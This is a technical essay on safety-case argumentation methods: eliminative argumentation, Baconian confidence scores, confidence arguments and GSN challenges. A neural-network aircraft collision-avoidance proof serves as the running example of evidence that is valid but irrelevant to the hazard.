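Reviewers can catch a true but irrelevant claim by looking for an undercutting defeater. Looking for an undermining defeater will not help, because the proof or measurement is correct. Looking for a rebutting defeater may not help either, because the system might happen to be safe, or its failures might be too rare for a reviewer to find one. The fault lies in the link between the evidence and the claim, which most arguments leave unstated. Eliminative argumentation requires authors to write this link as a rule and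 then list conditions under which the rule fails.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines the relevance of evidence as the strength of the inference from it. Its example is static analysis, in which a tool searches a program's code for errors without running it. The evidence is a report that the tool found none, and the claim is that the system is acceptably reliable. The tool may have missed errors of the kind it looks for, which is an undermining defeater. A better tool, or a second one, would help remove this doubt. The undercutting defeater is that the system may contain other kinds of error that no improvement to the tool would reveal, such as bad timing, a confusing user interface or mistaken requirements.

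BlackBerry QNX, which used the technique to certify its operating system in 2018, likewise valued being able to question the relevance of evidence as well as its validity.

### A perfect proof of the wrong thing

Mathematical proof is the hardest evidence to doubt, so it is a good test of the method. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, set out a template for arguments that rely on one. The claim is that a system S has a property P. The evidence is a proof that a model of the system, M, has a property Q, which restates P in the model's terms. The template then lists the standard doubts. The proof may contain a mistake, the model may not match the system, or Q may not be equivalent to P. (Strictly, Q need only imply P.)

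Goodenough and Weinstock try the template on a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem, which nobody doubts, proves that the third side is 5. But the claim is that the real side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. They calculate that if the measured sides could be off by 0.02 and the angle by one degree, confidence in the claim is only 66%. At 99% confidence, they can say only that the side is within 0.05 of 5. They could narrow that range by measuring the angle more accurately, but not by checking the proof again.

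Their more realistic example is an engine that only an authorised user should be able to start. A proof about a model of the login procedure shows that nobody can reach the "start engine" state without authorisation. One undercutting defeater is that the theorem may not correctly express what the designers meant by authorisation.

The same template fits the ACAS Xu argument. In the version below, the claim is that the networks' advisories keep the aircraft apart, and the evidence is the solver's proof of ϕ3. The argument goes directly from the evidence to the claim, as a hurried developer might write it.

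| Label | Element | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Claim | Aircraft that follow the advisories never have a near mid-air collision |
| R1 | Rebutting defeater | Unless there is an encounter in which following the advisories leads to one |
| IR1 | Inference rule | If there is no such encounter, then C1 is true |
| E1 | Evidence | The solver's report that ϕ3 holds on 42 networks |
| IR2 | Inference rule | If ϕ3 holds on the 42 networks, then there is no such encounter |
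| UM1 | Undermining defeater | But the solver read different networks from the ones that will fly |
| UM2 | Undermining defeater | But someone typed the bounds of ϕ3 incorrectly |
| UM3 | Undermining defeater | But a bug made the solver miss a counterexample |
| UM4 | Undermining defeater | But a rounding error made the solver miss a counterexample |
| UM5 | Undermining defeater | But someone recorded an unfinished run as a proof |
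| UC1 | Undercutting defeater | Unless one of the three untested networks fails to order a turn when it should |
| UC2 | Undercutting defeater | Unless a turn ordered within the bounds of ϕ3 comes too late to prevent a collision |
| UC3 | Undercutting defeater | Unless a collision can happen in an encounter outside those bounds |

IR1 is a tautology, so it gets an "OK". IR2 looks wrong once written down, because it generalizes from certain head-on encounters to all encounters.

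UC2 and UC3 are both true, and they show the gap. A turn within the bounds of ϕ3 comes too late, and the collisions that Bak and Tran describe all lie outside those bounds. The five undermining defeaters concern whether the solver proved ϕ3 on the right networks. A team could work on them for months and rerun everything with a second solver without learning anything about collisions.

R1 is also true, but Bak and Tran needed a new method of analysis to establish it, five years after the proof. A reviewer could have established UC2 in 2017 by dividing a distance by a speed. To sustain an undercutting defeater, a reviewer only has to show that the evidence doesn't rule out an accident, which can be much easier than finding one.

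Writing down the rule leaves a place for specific doubts about it, but somebody still has to think of them. An author can add only "Unless the inference is wrong" and mark it "assumed OK", or choose a rule too vague to test, such as "If the networks are verified, then they are safe".

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of the identified doubts about it have been removed. If i of n doubts have been removed, the claim's Baconian probability is i|n, read as "i out of n". In 2012 they wrote it with a slash, but stressed that it is not a fraction. 2|4 is not the same as 1|2, because it leaves two doubts instead of one.

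Their worked example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, which they define as one that makes the program fail every time the block runs. A single successful test passes through three of the blocks. There are eight doubts:

- Four rebutting defeaters, one for each block that might contain an egregious error. The test removes three.
- One undercutting defeater, that there are conditions in which the inference rule fails. The rule is that if every block has run successfully, none contains an egregious error. It is true by definition, so this doubt is removed too.
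- Three undermining defeaters: that the method for judging success is wrong, that the test was on a different version, and that the record of which blocks ran is wrong. Nobody has removed any of these.

The result is 4|8. The undercutting defeater was easy to remove because Goodenough and colleagues define an egregious error in a way that excludes errors that show up only sometimes, which are usually the ones worth worrying about. A narrow definition can thus improve the score without making the program any safer. The doubt about relevance remains at a higher step, where somebody uses "no egregious errors" to argue that the program works.

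To combine scores, authors pool the doubts. Suppose one subclaim has i of m doubts removed and another has j of n, and the parent claim has p doubts of its own, of which k are removed. If no doubt appears twice, the parent's score is

(i + j + k) | (m + n + p)

Authors should count a doubt only once if it applies to both subclaims.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of confidence has little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of them before testing and a 99.9% chance afterwards. Counting only the rebutting defeaters, the Baconian score goes from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the Baconian score because it shows what the test achieved. Repetition doesn't count towards the score, so if the doubt is that the system might fail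 more than once in 15,000 tests, another 15,000 successes add nothing.

The ACAS Xu argument shows how a reviewer who raises doubts about relevance can lower the developers' score. Suppose the developers began with only UM1 to UM5 and UC1, and removed all of them except UM4, the doubt about rounding errors. Their score is 5|6, which looks good. If a reviewer then adds UC2 and UC3, the score falls to 5|8, even though the aircraft is no more dangerous than before and the reviewer has made the most useful contribution so far.

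The fall is also much too small, because the score treats a doubt shown to be true the same as one nobody has examined. UC2 and UC3 are true, so the proof gives no reason to believe that the aircraft will stay apart, yet the score is still five doubts removed out of eight.

Trivial doubts make the problem worse. A case might list six doubts. Five of them, one for each page of the test report, are that a stray memory error corrupted the page. The sixth is that the property in the report has nothing to do with the hazard. Removing the first five gives 5|6, while removing only the sixth gives 1|6. A developer who has only checked the pages for corruption therefore scores much higher than one who has shown that the property is relevant to the hazard.

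### Graydon's critique and the reply

Graydon argues that the score keeps Cohen's notation without the conditions that made it meaningful. Cohen used i|n to express a rank. He ordered the tests for a given type of hypothesis, starting with those most likely to prove it false, and each test repeated the conditions of all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that reached test 4 had therefore survived everything that defeated a hypothesis stopped at test 3. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and counted the doubts instead, so a higher number need not mean better support.

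Graydon's example is a claim about software that rests on a test report. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that random bit flips in a computer's memory corrupted the report while someone was typing it. The bit flips are possible but extremely unlikely to matter, yet both doubts count equally in the score. He also objects to comparing scores between arguments, since different types of argument are open to different doubts.

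The proponents partly anticipated this. In 2012 they acknowledged that defeaters differ in likelihood and importance, and planned to study how to account for those differences. They also warned against comparing scores. In the program above, counting blocks gives the test a score of 3|4 and counting the two paths gives it 1|2, although one doubt remains in both cases. They advise looking at the remaining doubts and ignoring the denominator.

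Their main answer on importance, which Graydon quotes from their later work, is that sensible developers would not list trivial doubts, just as they would not list wildly improbable hazards in a safety case. Graydon replies that honest people can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts, as the example of blocks and paths shows. Most doubts might be similar enough in practice for the count to work, but he found no study that had tested this. He recommends renaming the count and telling readers that nobody has validated it.

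Graydon is right about the number, and counting only the remaining doubts does not fix the problem. In the example with six doubts, the developer who checked the pages has one doubt left and the other has five, so the wrong developer still scores better. A reader who reads the doubts instead of counting them will see the difference immediately.

Cohen's original version would have handled ACAS Xu better. If UC2 came first in an ordered list, the argument would fail there and its grade would be 0|8, however many clerical doubts the developers had removed. But someone would have to justify the order, and Graydon doubts that safety engineers always have the evidence to do so. A less ambitious rule would be to settle doubts about relevance before spending money on the others.

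Later users of the method have moved away from counting. Diemert and colleagues grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and ask authors to explain each grade. For a sorting routine, they judge that code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has no defects, and that a formal proof would raise this to high. Diemert's newer method uses phrases such as "very high belief" and rules for combining them. These grades still depend on judgement, but they let an author give a decisive doubt more weight than a trivial one.

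### Should a safety case argue for safety or against danger?

Bloomfield and colleagues describe eliminative argumentation as an attempt to refute the claim "the system is unsafe". The claim at the top of the diagram is usually still positive, but the work consists of defeating everything that might make it false. Assurance 2.0 instead builds a positive argument that the system is safe, and attaches defeaters wherever the argument's writers or reviewers have doubts.

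The argument for the negative form is mainly psychological. Diemert and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to prove a system safe is prone to confirmation bias, and that traditional notations have no natural place to express doubt or record remaining risk. They cite the Nimrod safety case as an example. Goodenough and colleagues add that the negative form shows what each piece of evidence is for, because the diagram connects it to the doubt it removes.

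Bloomfield and colleagues accept that people are biased and agree that developers should deliberately look for doubts. But they expect the layers of review in a regulated industry to catch most undue optimism, and they see a confirmed defeater as temporary. Once somebody finds a real fault, the developers should fix the system or the argument and keep the defeater only as a comment for future readers. The finished argument is then a direct explanation of why the system is safe.

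Several organisations had a part in the Nimrod safety case and approved it despite its flaws, which is a reason not to rely on layers of review. But the document listed most of its hazards as open or unclassified and the reviewers signed it regardless, so a notation that displayed doubts more prominently might not have changed the outcome.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that negating each claim in a positive argument may not produce a valid negative one. For example, "if both engines work, the aircraft can fly" does not imply "if one engine fails, the aircraft cannot fly". Inferring the second from the first is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. The negated version follows only if the original statement is true in both directions.

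To refute "the system is unsafe" by removing the doubts D₁ to Dₙ, the authors need to know that an unsafe system would make at least one of those doubts true:

unsafe ⇒ D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ

In other words, the list of doubts must be complete. The positive form seems to avoid this requirement, but it needs the premise that if none of the doubts is true, the system is safe:

¬D₁ ∧ ¬D₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Dₙ ⇒ safe

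In ordinary logic these are the same statement, so choosing one form over the other doesn't solve the problem of completeness, although it may change whether people notice it. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only shifts the question from whether the subclaims are sufficient to "Have all doubts been identified?" Answering that takes a further argument, for example that experienced people used a systematic method, and some doubt will still remain.

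An example from Bloomfield and colleagues shows how positive and negative arguments can have the same gap. An electrician has installed a new light and wants to argue that it is OK. The electrician can argue positively that the bulb, switch and wiring all work, or negatively that none of them is faulty. Both arguments seem complete until somebody asks whether the light will still work next month. Neither covers wear, because the electrician took "OK" to mean "OK now". Adding a fourth component to the list would not have corrected this mistake about what the claim meant.

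Goodenough and colleagues report that people new to eliminative argumentation are often disturbed that there is always another possible doubt. They reply that every safety case is open to further doubt, because new information can overturn it, and that their method only makes this visible. They compare the list of defeaters to a list of hazards, which engineers also never expect to be complete.

In practice the two approaches have become more similar. The original version of eliminative argumentation did not allow one claim to support another directly, so authors had to turn every supporting point into the removal of a doubt. Diemert and colleagues dropped this restriction because they found it useful to break complex claims into simpler ones. In Diemert's recent account, developers first build a positive argument from claims and evidence, then challenge it when they evaluate it. Assurance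 2.0 lets authors use a refutation as a step in a positive case. The main remaining difference is that eliminative argumentation keeps an answered doubt in the argument, because resolving that doubt is the reason for believing the claim, while Assurance 2.0 turns it into a comment. A reader of an Assurance 2.0 case who wants to know whether anyone questioned the relevance of a proof has to look in the comments.

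## Confidence arguments: a separate case for each step

A third method, besides eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0, is to address doubts about a safety case in a separate argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting a safety case into a safety argument, which covers how the developers have controlled each hazard, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to trust the safety argument.

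Confidence arguments were meant to fix safety cases that had grown long and disorganized. Writers included anything that passed the test "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?", so they mixed claims about hazards with claims about how carefully people had worked. They added some material "just in case", and readers lost track of how any of it related to risk.

Hawkins and colleagues therefore require everything in the safety argument to have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Every claim must be about the system, its parts or their properties, so a claim that the testers were competent belongs in the confidence argument.

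This rule would remove a lot of clutter, but an author could easily believe that ϕ3 satisfies it, because ϕ3 has the right form: it describes a property of a part of the system. Somebody has to work out that a turn within ϕ3's bounds comes too late, so ϕ3 has no role in the chain of causes.

### Assurance claim points

Hawkins and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of diagramming arguments in safety engineering. In GSN, claims are "goals" and evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and "context" gives background such as a list of hazards. Every link in the diagram is an assertion that the author has not yet defended. Hawkins and colleagues mark each of these links with a small black square, called an assurance claim point, which refers to a confidence argument.

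A claim point on an inference concerns whether the subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim. A claim point on context concerns whether the background information is right for this system, and one on evidence concerns whether the evidence supports the claim above it.

The example is an imaginary insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument covers five hazards, including infection and electric shock. One claim point concerns whether dealing with those hazards is enough to make the pump safe. Four others concern the context: the design documents, the hazard list, the description of patients and settings, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Lower down, the argument distinguishes infusions the patient commanded from those the patient did not. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so another claim point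 concerns whether this distinction is defined clearly enough to classify an infusion ordered by an attacker.

The author must argue separately that each item of context or evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate. Hawkins and colleagues separate the two because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and an author might otherwise argue only that. In the ACAS Xu case, for instance, a developer could argue at length that the solver is reliable without mentioning collisions.

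### Recording and accepting assurance deficits

Each confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things: that there are good grounds for the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. For example, if a developer claims that some code always returns a value but nobody has checked it for infinite loops, the missing check is a deficit. The result of that check might support the claim or refute it, so reviewers can also use a list of deficits to decide where to look for counter-evidence.

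The author lists the deficits at each claim point and argues that each one is acceptable. To support this, the author must argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument does not depend much on the missing knowledge, or both. In the pump example, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Hawkins and colleagues answer that nobody has reported such faults in the program, and that tests of the pump itself would expose an error in the document.

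If a deficit is unacceptable, the developers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, change the safety argument or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. They will never remove every deficit, so Hawkins and colleagues say the effort spent on each one should reflect its risk. Experts judge that risk from how likely the affected assertion is to be false and how badly that would damage the main argument.

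Requiring only one of the two supports is lenient, because a lack of reported problems is weak evidence for a new system that few people have used. The pump example goes further than the rule requires and includes both supports for the word processor.

### The confidence argument for ACAS Xu

Suppose a developer argues directly from "ϕ3 holds on the networks" to "the advisories keep the aircraft apart". At a claim point on that inference, the developer must address whether ϕ3 is relevant to keeping the aircraft apart and whether it is enough.

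The developer would first need grounds for the inference. A turn within the bounds of ϕ3 comes too late, so the developer could not use the obvious grounds, that turning away from an oncoming aircraft helps to avoid it. The proof is only a spot check on the training, which is much weaker support. The developer would then list the deficits.

| Deficit | Is counter-evidence unlikely? | Can the argument do without this knowledge? | Acceptable? |
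|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a turn within the bounds of ϕ3 comes in time | No: distance divided by closing speed shows that it comes too late | No | No |
| What happens in encounters outside those bounds | No: Bak and Tran found collisions there | No | No |
| What a series of advisories does to the aircraft's path | No: in one collision, repeated right turns took the ownship into the intruder's path | No | No |
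| Whether ϕ3 holds on the three untested networks | Unknown | Probably, because a turn may well be unnecessary in the cases they cover | Probably |

The developer cannot complete this confidence argument. One for the claim point on the solver's output would be much stronger, since Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding error. Separating the two claim points lets a reader see that the proof is fairly trustworthy but the step above it is not.

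More evidence about ϕ3 would not help much, because proving it on the other three networks would remove only the last deficit. The developer could address the rest by switching to the argument based on Bak and Tran's analysis. This would mean changing the design to the rounded system, restricting its use to fast aircraft and making a new safety argument.

A developer who had never searched for collisions might write "no collisions are known" in the second and third rows and call both deficits acceptable, so a reviewer should ask what search supports that statement. The first row is harder to evade because anyone can check it by doing the division.

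### Relevance, directness and coverage

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly had earlier proposed judging evidence by its relevance, coverage and independence. They defined relevance as how directly the evidence addresses a claim, coverage as how much of the claim it addresses, and independence as how far different items of evidence rely on different approaches.

In their view, direct evidence is the most relevant. For a claim that software responds on time, this could be an analysis of the software's longest possible running time. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example, that the analysis was done on the delivered version. Hawkins and colleagues would put much of this backing evidence in the confidence argument.

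To illustrate coverage, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly describe a component that depends on four resources, such as input buffers. An analysis of two of them has 50% coverage. Two such analyses do not necessarily add up to 100%, since both may examine the same two resources. They also object that requirements such as MC/DC test coverage are not stated in terms of hazards. They would ask whether the analysts had examined every component that could contribute to the hazard.

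ϕ3 does badly on both measures. It is indirect evidence about collisions, because it concerns the scores inside a network and not the distance between aircraft. Its coverage looks high if the developer counts networks, since it holds on 42 of 45. But its bounds include only 300 of the 60,760 feet over which the system operates, and about 2% of the directions from which an intruder can approach. That is roughly one in 10,000 combinations of distance and direction, even before the limits on speed and heading.

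*Combining Software Evidence*, a 2005 paper by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, offers a more practical test. It describes a subclaim's relevance as the extent to which it entails the parent claim. It also borrows Govier's distinction between two ways several subclaims can support a parent. In convergent support, each subclaim independently supports the whole parent claim. In linked support, each covers a different part, and the argument fails if any is missing.

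ϕ3 cannot establish by itself that the aircraft stay apart, so it could only be part of a linked argument. The developer would then have to name the other subclaims that complete it. The other nine properties that Katz and colleagues checked will not do, because they were not designed to divide collision avoidance into parts. In an argument based on Bak and Tran's analysis, a reviewer could delete ϕ3 and lose nothing, which is a good sign that it was never relevant.

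The current GSN standard, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), treats directness, coverage and relevance as separate criteria for reviewers. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains it. The standard gives process evidence for a claim about a product as an example of indirect support. Its examples of poor relevance include citing "the sky is blue" as a reason to think a system safe, and citing tests of an earlier version of the software. It advises reviewers to name the specific problem, because "lack of coverage" helps an author more than "insufficient argument". The wording matters for ϕ3, because a developer told only of a "lack of coverage" might prove many more properties of the same kind.

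The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) suggests that authors state and justify the relevance of evidence where it is not obvious. The English description of ϕ3 makes its relevance seem obvious, so an author following this guidance might not justify it.

### A search that found 127 defeaters

A separate confidence argument makes it harder to see a step and its justification together. *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) instead proposes attaching a "rationale" to each strategy. The rationale explains why these premises justify this claim in this context, and the confidence claims beneath it support that explanation. The context matters because, for example, a test method that suits one software module may not suit another that runs several tasks at once. Their software can show or hide the confidence claims.

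Researchers tried the idea on an assurance case that Kansas State University had written for an infusion pump. The case had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. The reviewer started with a checklist of five types of defeater. One type attacked the evidence, one attacked the claim, and three attacked the inference rule or its use. The checklist proved too general, and the reviewer soon found it more efficient to search for defeaters without it. Sorting the doubts by type was also difficult, because a situation in which a claim fails might count as evidence against the claim or as a sign that the inference rule was incomplete.

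The reviewer recorded only doubts that seemed credible, 127 in total. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then grouped them into a new 13-item checklist, so the checklist did not guide the search.

| Subject | Defeater | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference rule | No rule given | 3.1% |
| | Wrong rule | 9.4% |
| | Rule not sufficiently justified | 9.4% |
| | Rule does not specify all the premises it needs | 17.3% |
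| | Rule leaves out a particular situation or counter-evidence | 5.5% |
| | Rule ignores how the premises affect one another | 4.7% |
| Premises | Required premise missing | 11.0% |
| | Unnecessary premise with an unclear role | 0.8% |
| | Premise that belongs in the confidence argument | 0.8% |
| | Unreliable or faulty premise | 15.7% |
| | Unclear or unverifiable premise | 15.7% |
| Context | Required context missing | 4.7% |
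| | Wrong context | 1.6% |

About half of the defeaters concerned the inference rule, and a reviewer who checked only the evidence could have missed them. But the pump case was a deliberately incomplete draft, and few of its inference rules were explained. A finished industrial case might produce a different mix of defeaters. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński could not say whether 127 was a lot because they had no earlier review for comparison. They wanted to validate the checklist on real cases.

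Only one defeater was an unnecessary premise with an unclear role, the checklist item closest to a true claim that does not bear on the hazard. Other such claims may be among the wrong inference rules. A reviewer who used this checklist on ϕ3 would still have to recognise that the rule was wrong, and the checklist does not explain how.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then answered a sample of the defeaters. Their example is a claim that a software function works correctly, supported by module tests that cover its requirements. A reviewer might doubt the test report, doubt that this kind of test is enough, or suspect that users have reported errors that nobody fixed. A confidence claim can address each doubt. In the pump case, they resolved some of the problems by correcting the main argument, so those problems needed no confidence argument.

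### Challenging a link

The 2021 GSN standard also has a dialectic extension, which lets reviewers draw their objections on the author's diagram. A reviewer adds a claim or piece of evidence and connects it by a dashed arrow to what it challenges, which can be any element or any link between elements. A cross marks an element or link that a challenge has defeated.

Reviewers can challenge a link when they doubt that the evidence is relevant to the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge valid evidence when the problem is the inference drawn from it. For ACAS Xu, a reviewer could draw an arrow from the closing-speed calculation to the link between ϕ3 and "the advisories keep the aircraft apart", and cross out the link. The proof would not be crossed out, because nothing is wrong with it. The parent claim would lose its support, but could still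 be true. The collisions Bak and Tran found show that it is false, so a reviewer would use them to challenge the claim itself.

If several subclaims support one parent claim, the notation treats the inference from them as a single unit. The reviewer cannot cross out the link from just one subclaim, so they must add a strategy above the subclaims and challenge that strategy. Saying that one subclaim out of five is irrelevant therefore takes more care.

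The author can reply to a challenge by challenging it in turn. The standard leaves experts to judge whether a defeat spreads up the diagram. For instance, a claim that loses its field evidence may survive on its other support, though it will be weaker. The standard's guidance on the extension uses "rebut" for a challenge made by a supported claim and "undercut" for one made by evidence, whatever the target. Doubts about relevance are therefore identified by arrows that point at links or strategies, not by either term.

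### Choosing a method

The three methods ask for similar information but put it in different places.

| | Confidence arguments | Eliminative argumentation | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An extra argument for each claim point | An answer to every listed doubt, and to doubts about the answers | A justification and usually a side claim for each step, plus work on any defeaters |
| Readability | A short main argument, with the reasons for trusting it elsewhere | Doubts and answers together in a larger diagram | A direct positive argument, with answered doubts in comments |
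| Who writes the doubts | Mostly the developers, though reviewers can add challenges | Mostly the developers, as they build or evaluate the argument | Developers and reviewers |
| How an author can avoid the relevance question | Leave out the claim point, or call the strategy standard practice | Write a vague rule, or mark it "assumed OK" | Write a vague side claim and wait for someone to object |

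Hawkins and colleagues reported that early use of confidence arguments made the main argument clearer and shorter, but they gave no figures. The total work can still be large. Their argument for an insulin pump already has ten claim points with only part of the argument for one of its five hazards expanded. For large cases, they suggest starting with the steps that contribute most to reducing risk. This is sensible, but a developer who wrongly believes that ϕ3 prevents collisions will also misjudge how much it reduces risk.

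Their example also shows how an author might skip the question of relevance. They remark that the confidence argument for the step from dealing with the hazards to the pump being safe is simple to construct, because arguing over hazards is widely accepted. That reasoning is fair for such a general step, but an author could also cite the wide acceptance of formal proof without explaining what a particular proof has to do with a particular hazard.

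Confidence arguments suit teams that already use GSN, because these teams can add claim points without rewriting the case. Claim points remain in use, and *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes a similar device for linking the main argument to a separate one about safety in operation. Eliminative argumentation is better if readers need to see the doubts and their answers together. Assurance 2.0 is a good choice if the final readers mainly want a direct explanation of why the system is safe and reviewers have time to challenge it first.

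The choice of notation may matter less than the notations' designers once hoped. Hawkins now argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that improving how safety cases are produced will do more good than new notations and tools. One useful improvement would be to require authors to justify every inference between a proof or measurement and the hazard, however they prioritise the rest. Each of these inferences would need a claim point in GSN, a specific rule with its own defeaters in eliminative argumentation, or a side claim in Assurance 2.0 that someone other than its author has tried to refute.

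## Searching for doubts about relevance

Side claims, inference rules and claim points give reviewers a place to record doubts, but reviewers still have to find those doubts. Even engineers who use eliminative argumentation may miss relevant defeaters, according to *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to document the search as they would in a hazard log. The five procedures below are for finding doubts about relevance. Most need only the written argument and the hazard analysis.

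### Work backwards from an accident

Someone who reads an argument upwards from the evidence starts with whatever the developers chose to verify. A reviewer can avoid this by starting from an accident:

1. Pick a hazard from the hazard analysis and describe a specific accident that it could cause.
2. Ask whether the top claim would have to be false for the accident to happen.
3. If so, ask the same about each claim directly below it, including the side claim.
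4. Follow the false claims downwards until there are no more.

If the last false claim rests directly on evidence, something is wrong with the evidence. If it is a side claim, the doubt is about relevance, and the evidence itself may be good.

In the ACAS Xu encounter where the networks turned a slow aircraft back into the intruder's path, the top claim, that aircraft using the networks are safe from collision, is false. So is the claim that the advisories keep the aircraft apart. The claims about accurate sensors and immediate compliance are true, because Bak and Tran assumed both. One level further down, the claim that the networks order a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead may well be true. The side claim, that ordering such turns is enough to prevent any collision, must be false. The search stops at this side claim, before reaching the proof of ϕ3.

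The description of the accident has to be specific. If it leaves out whether the sensors worked, for example, the reviewer cannot tell which claims are false. For claims about probability, the reviewer should ask a looser question, whether the claim makes the accident less likely, because a system that fails less than once in a million hours can still fail today.

If a verified claim could remain true in every accident the reviewer considers, it protects against none of them. Searching backward from accidents in this way is safer than deleting the claim to see whether the argument still works. The argument could still work after a developer deleted one of two independent barriers, so the deletion test could make a useful barrier look irrelevant. The backward search finds both barriers because both would have to fail for the accident to happen.

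### Suppose the claim is true and build an accident anyway

A reviewer can also accept the verified claim exactly as worded and try to describe an accident it would still allow, by imagining the worst system that would satisfy it. A network that output a strong left turn in every situation would satisfy ϕ3, because it would never output "clear of conflict". The aircraft would fly in a circle every two minutes, regardless of what was in its path.

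This doesn't show that ϕ3 is irrelevant, because most useful claims leave some accidents possible. Good brakes don't stop another car from hitting yours from behind, but they still matter to safety. The reviewer should therefore also suppose that the claim is false, keep everything else the same, and see whether more accidents become possible.

| Can the accident happen if the claim is true? | Is it more likely if the claim is false? | The claim is |
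|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Enough to exclude the accident |
| Yes | Yes | Relevant but too weak |
| Yes | No | Irrelevant to the accident |

ϕ3 belongs in the last row, because within its bounds two aircraft at the same altitude pass within 500 feet of each other whether or not the network orders a turn.

The same test works on requirements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. One template replaces the claim that a system has some property, such as being safe, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The side claim is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, and so capture the property. A reviewer can test this side claim by assuming that the system meets every requirement and looking for a way it could still lack the property.

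### Try the inference on past accidents

The reviewer can check whether an inference would have made a system seem safe just before it crashed. To do this, the reviewer rewrites the inference as a general rule without the system's name, collects accidents involving similar systems, and checks whether each of those systems satisfied the rule before its accident. For example, the Nimrod satisfied the rule "if an aircraft has flown successfully for 30 years, it is safe" on 1 September 2006, the day before it crashed.

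One accident refutes a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions, but not a rule that systems meeting certain conditions are *probably* safe. To judge the second kind of rule, the reviewer needs to know how many systems satisfied it and how many of those had accidents. Thirty years without a serious fire is still stronger evidence of safety than ten years without one.

A new system may have no accident record, but reviewers can use simulated accidents instead. ϕ3 held in all four collisions that Bak and Tran describe, so each one is a counterexample to the rule "if ϕ3 holds, the aircraft stay apart". An inference that passes this test may still fail in a kind of accident that nobody has seen, so the test is better at finding bad inferences than at confirming good ones.

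Accidents also led to one of the first studies of bad reasoning in safety cases, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Greenwell, Knight and colleagues began to suspect such reasoning after analysing system failures. One of these failures, in a system meant to warn when an aircraft is too low, contributed to a major airline accident.

### Compare the tested system with the one in use

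Evidence always comes from a particular version of a system in particular conditions. The reviewer lists these next to the version and conditions that the top claim covers and asks whether each difference could change the result. The table compares the proof of ϕ3 with a collision avoidance system in service.

| | The proof of ϕ3 | The system in service | Could the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
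| Networks | 42, one at a time | 45, with frequent switches between them | Yes, because a collision can build up over many advisories |
| Result | Which advisory has the lowest score | The paths of two aircraft | Yes, because a turn can come too late |
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | Up to 60,760 feet | Yes, because the time to act is much earlier |
| Inputs | Exact | Sensor readings with errors | Yes, because an error can change the advisory |
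| Response | None | An aircraft that takes time to turn | Yes, because a delay leaves less time to get clear |

For each difference that could matter, the argument needs a claim that connects the two columns. If it has none, the reviewer raises a defeater. Greenwell and colleagues call an argument an "oversimplification" if it uses results from a model without showing that the model matches the system.

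The list should also include the passage of time, because an ageing aircraft may no longer match its design. Software can change much faster, so a reviewer may have to repeat the comparison after each update.

This procedure finds claims about the wrong system or setting, but it can miss a claim that was irrelevant from the start. Even if the tested network perfectly matched the network in service, ϕ3 would be no more relevant to collisions.

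### Build a counter-case

A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a more ambitious version, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. Their version requires evidence that the system is dangerous, whereas an ordinary counter-case only requires reviewers to find a gap in the safety case.

In the ambitious version, reviewers build a counter-case. They write down the opposite of the top claim, split it into the different ways it could be true, and look for the best support for each, which may include the developers' own evidence. They then mark each item of evidence in the original case according to whether it contradicts the counter-case. An item that is consistent with the whole counter-case does not help to decide whether the system is safe.

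For ACAS Xu, the counter-case would claim that aircraft following the advisories can have a near mid-air collision. Its evidence would be the collisions that Bak and Tran replayed on the original networks. Nothing in the counter-case contradicts ϕ3, and its writers could even list the proof of ϕ3 among their premises. Evidence that the sensor data is accurate would not contradict the counter-case either, but it would still be useful because it rules out other ways for the aircraft to collide. Reviewers should therefore consider several kinds of accident before they dismiss an item of evidence.

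The counter-case has to meet the same standards as the original. If it relies on a simulated accident, its writers must show that the simulation is realistic. Without this rule, a determined team could build a counter-case against any system from far-fetched accidents.

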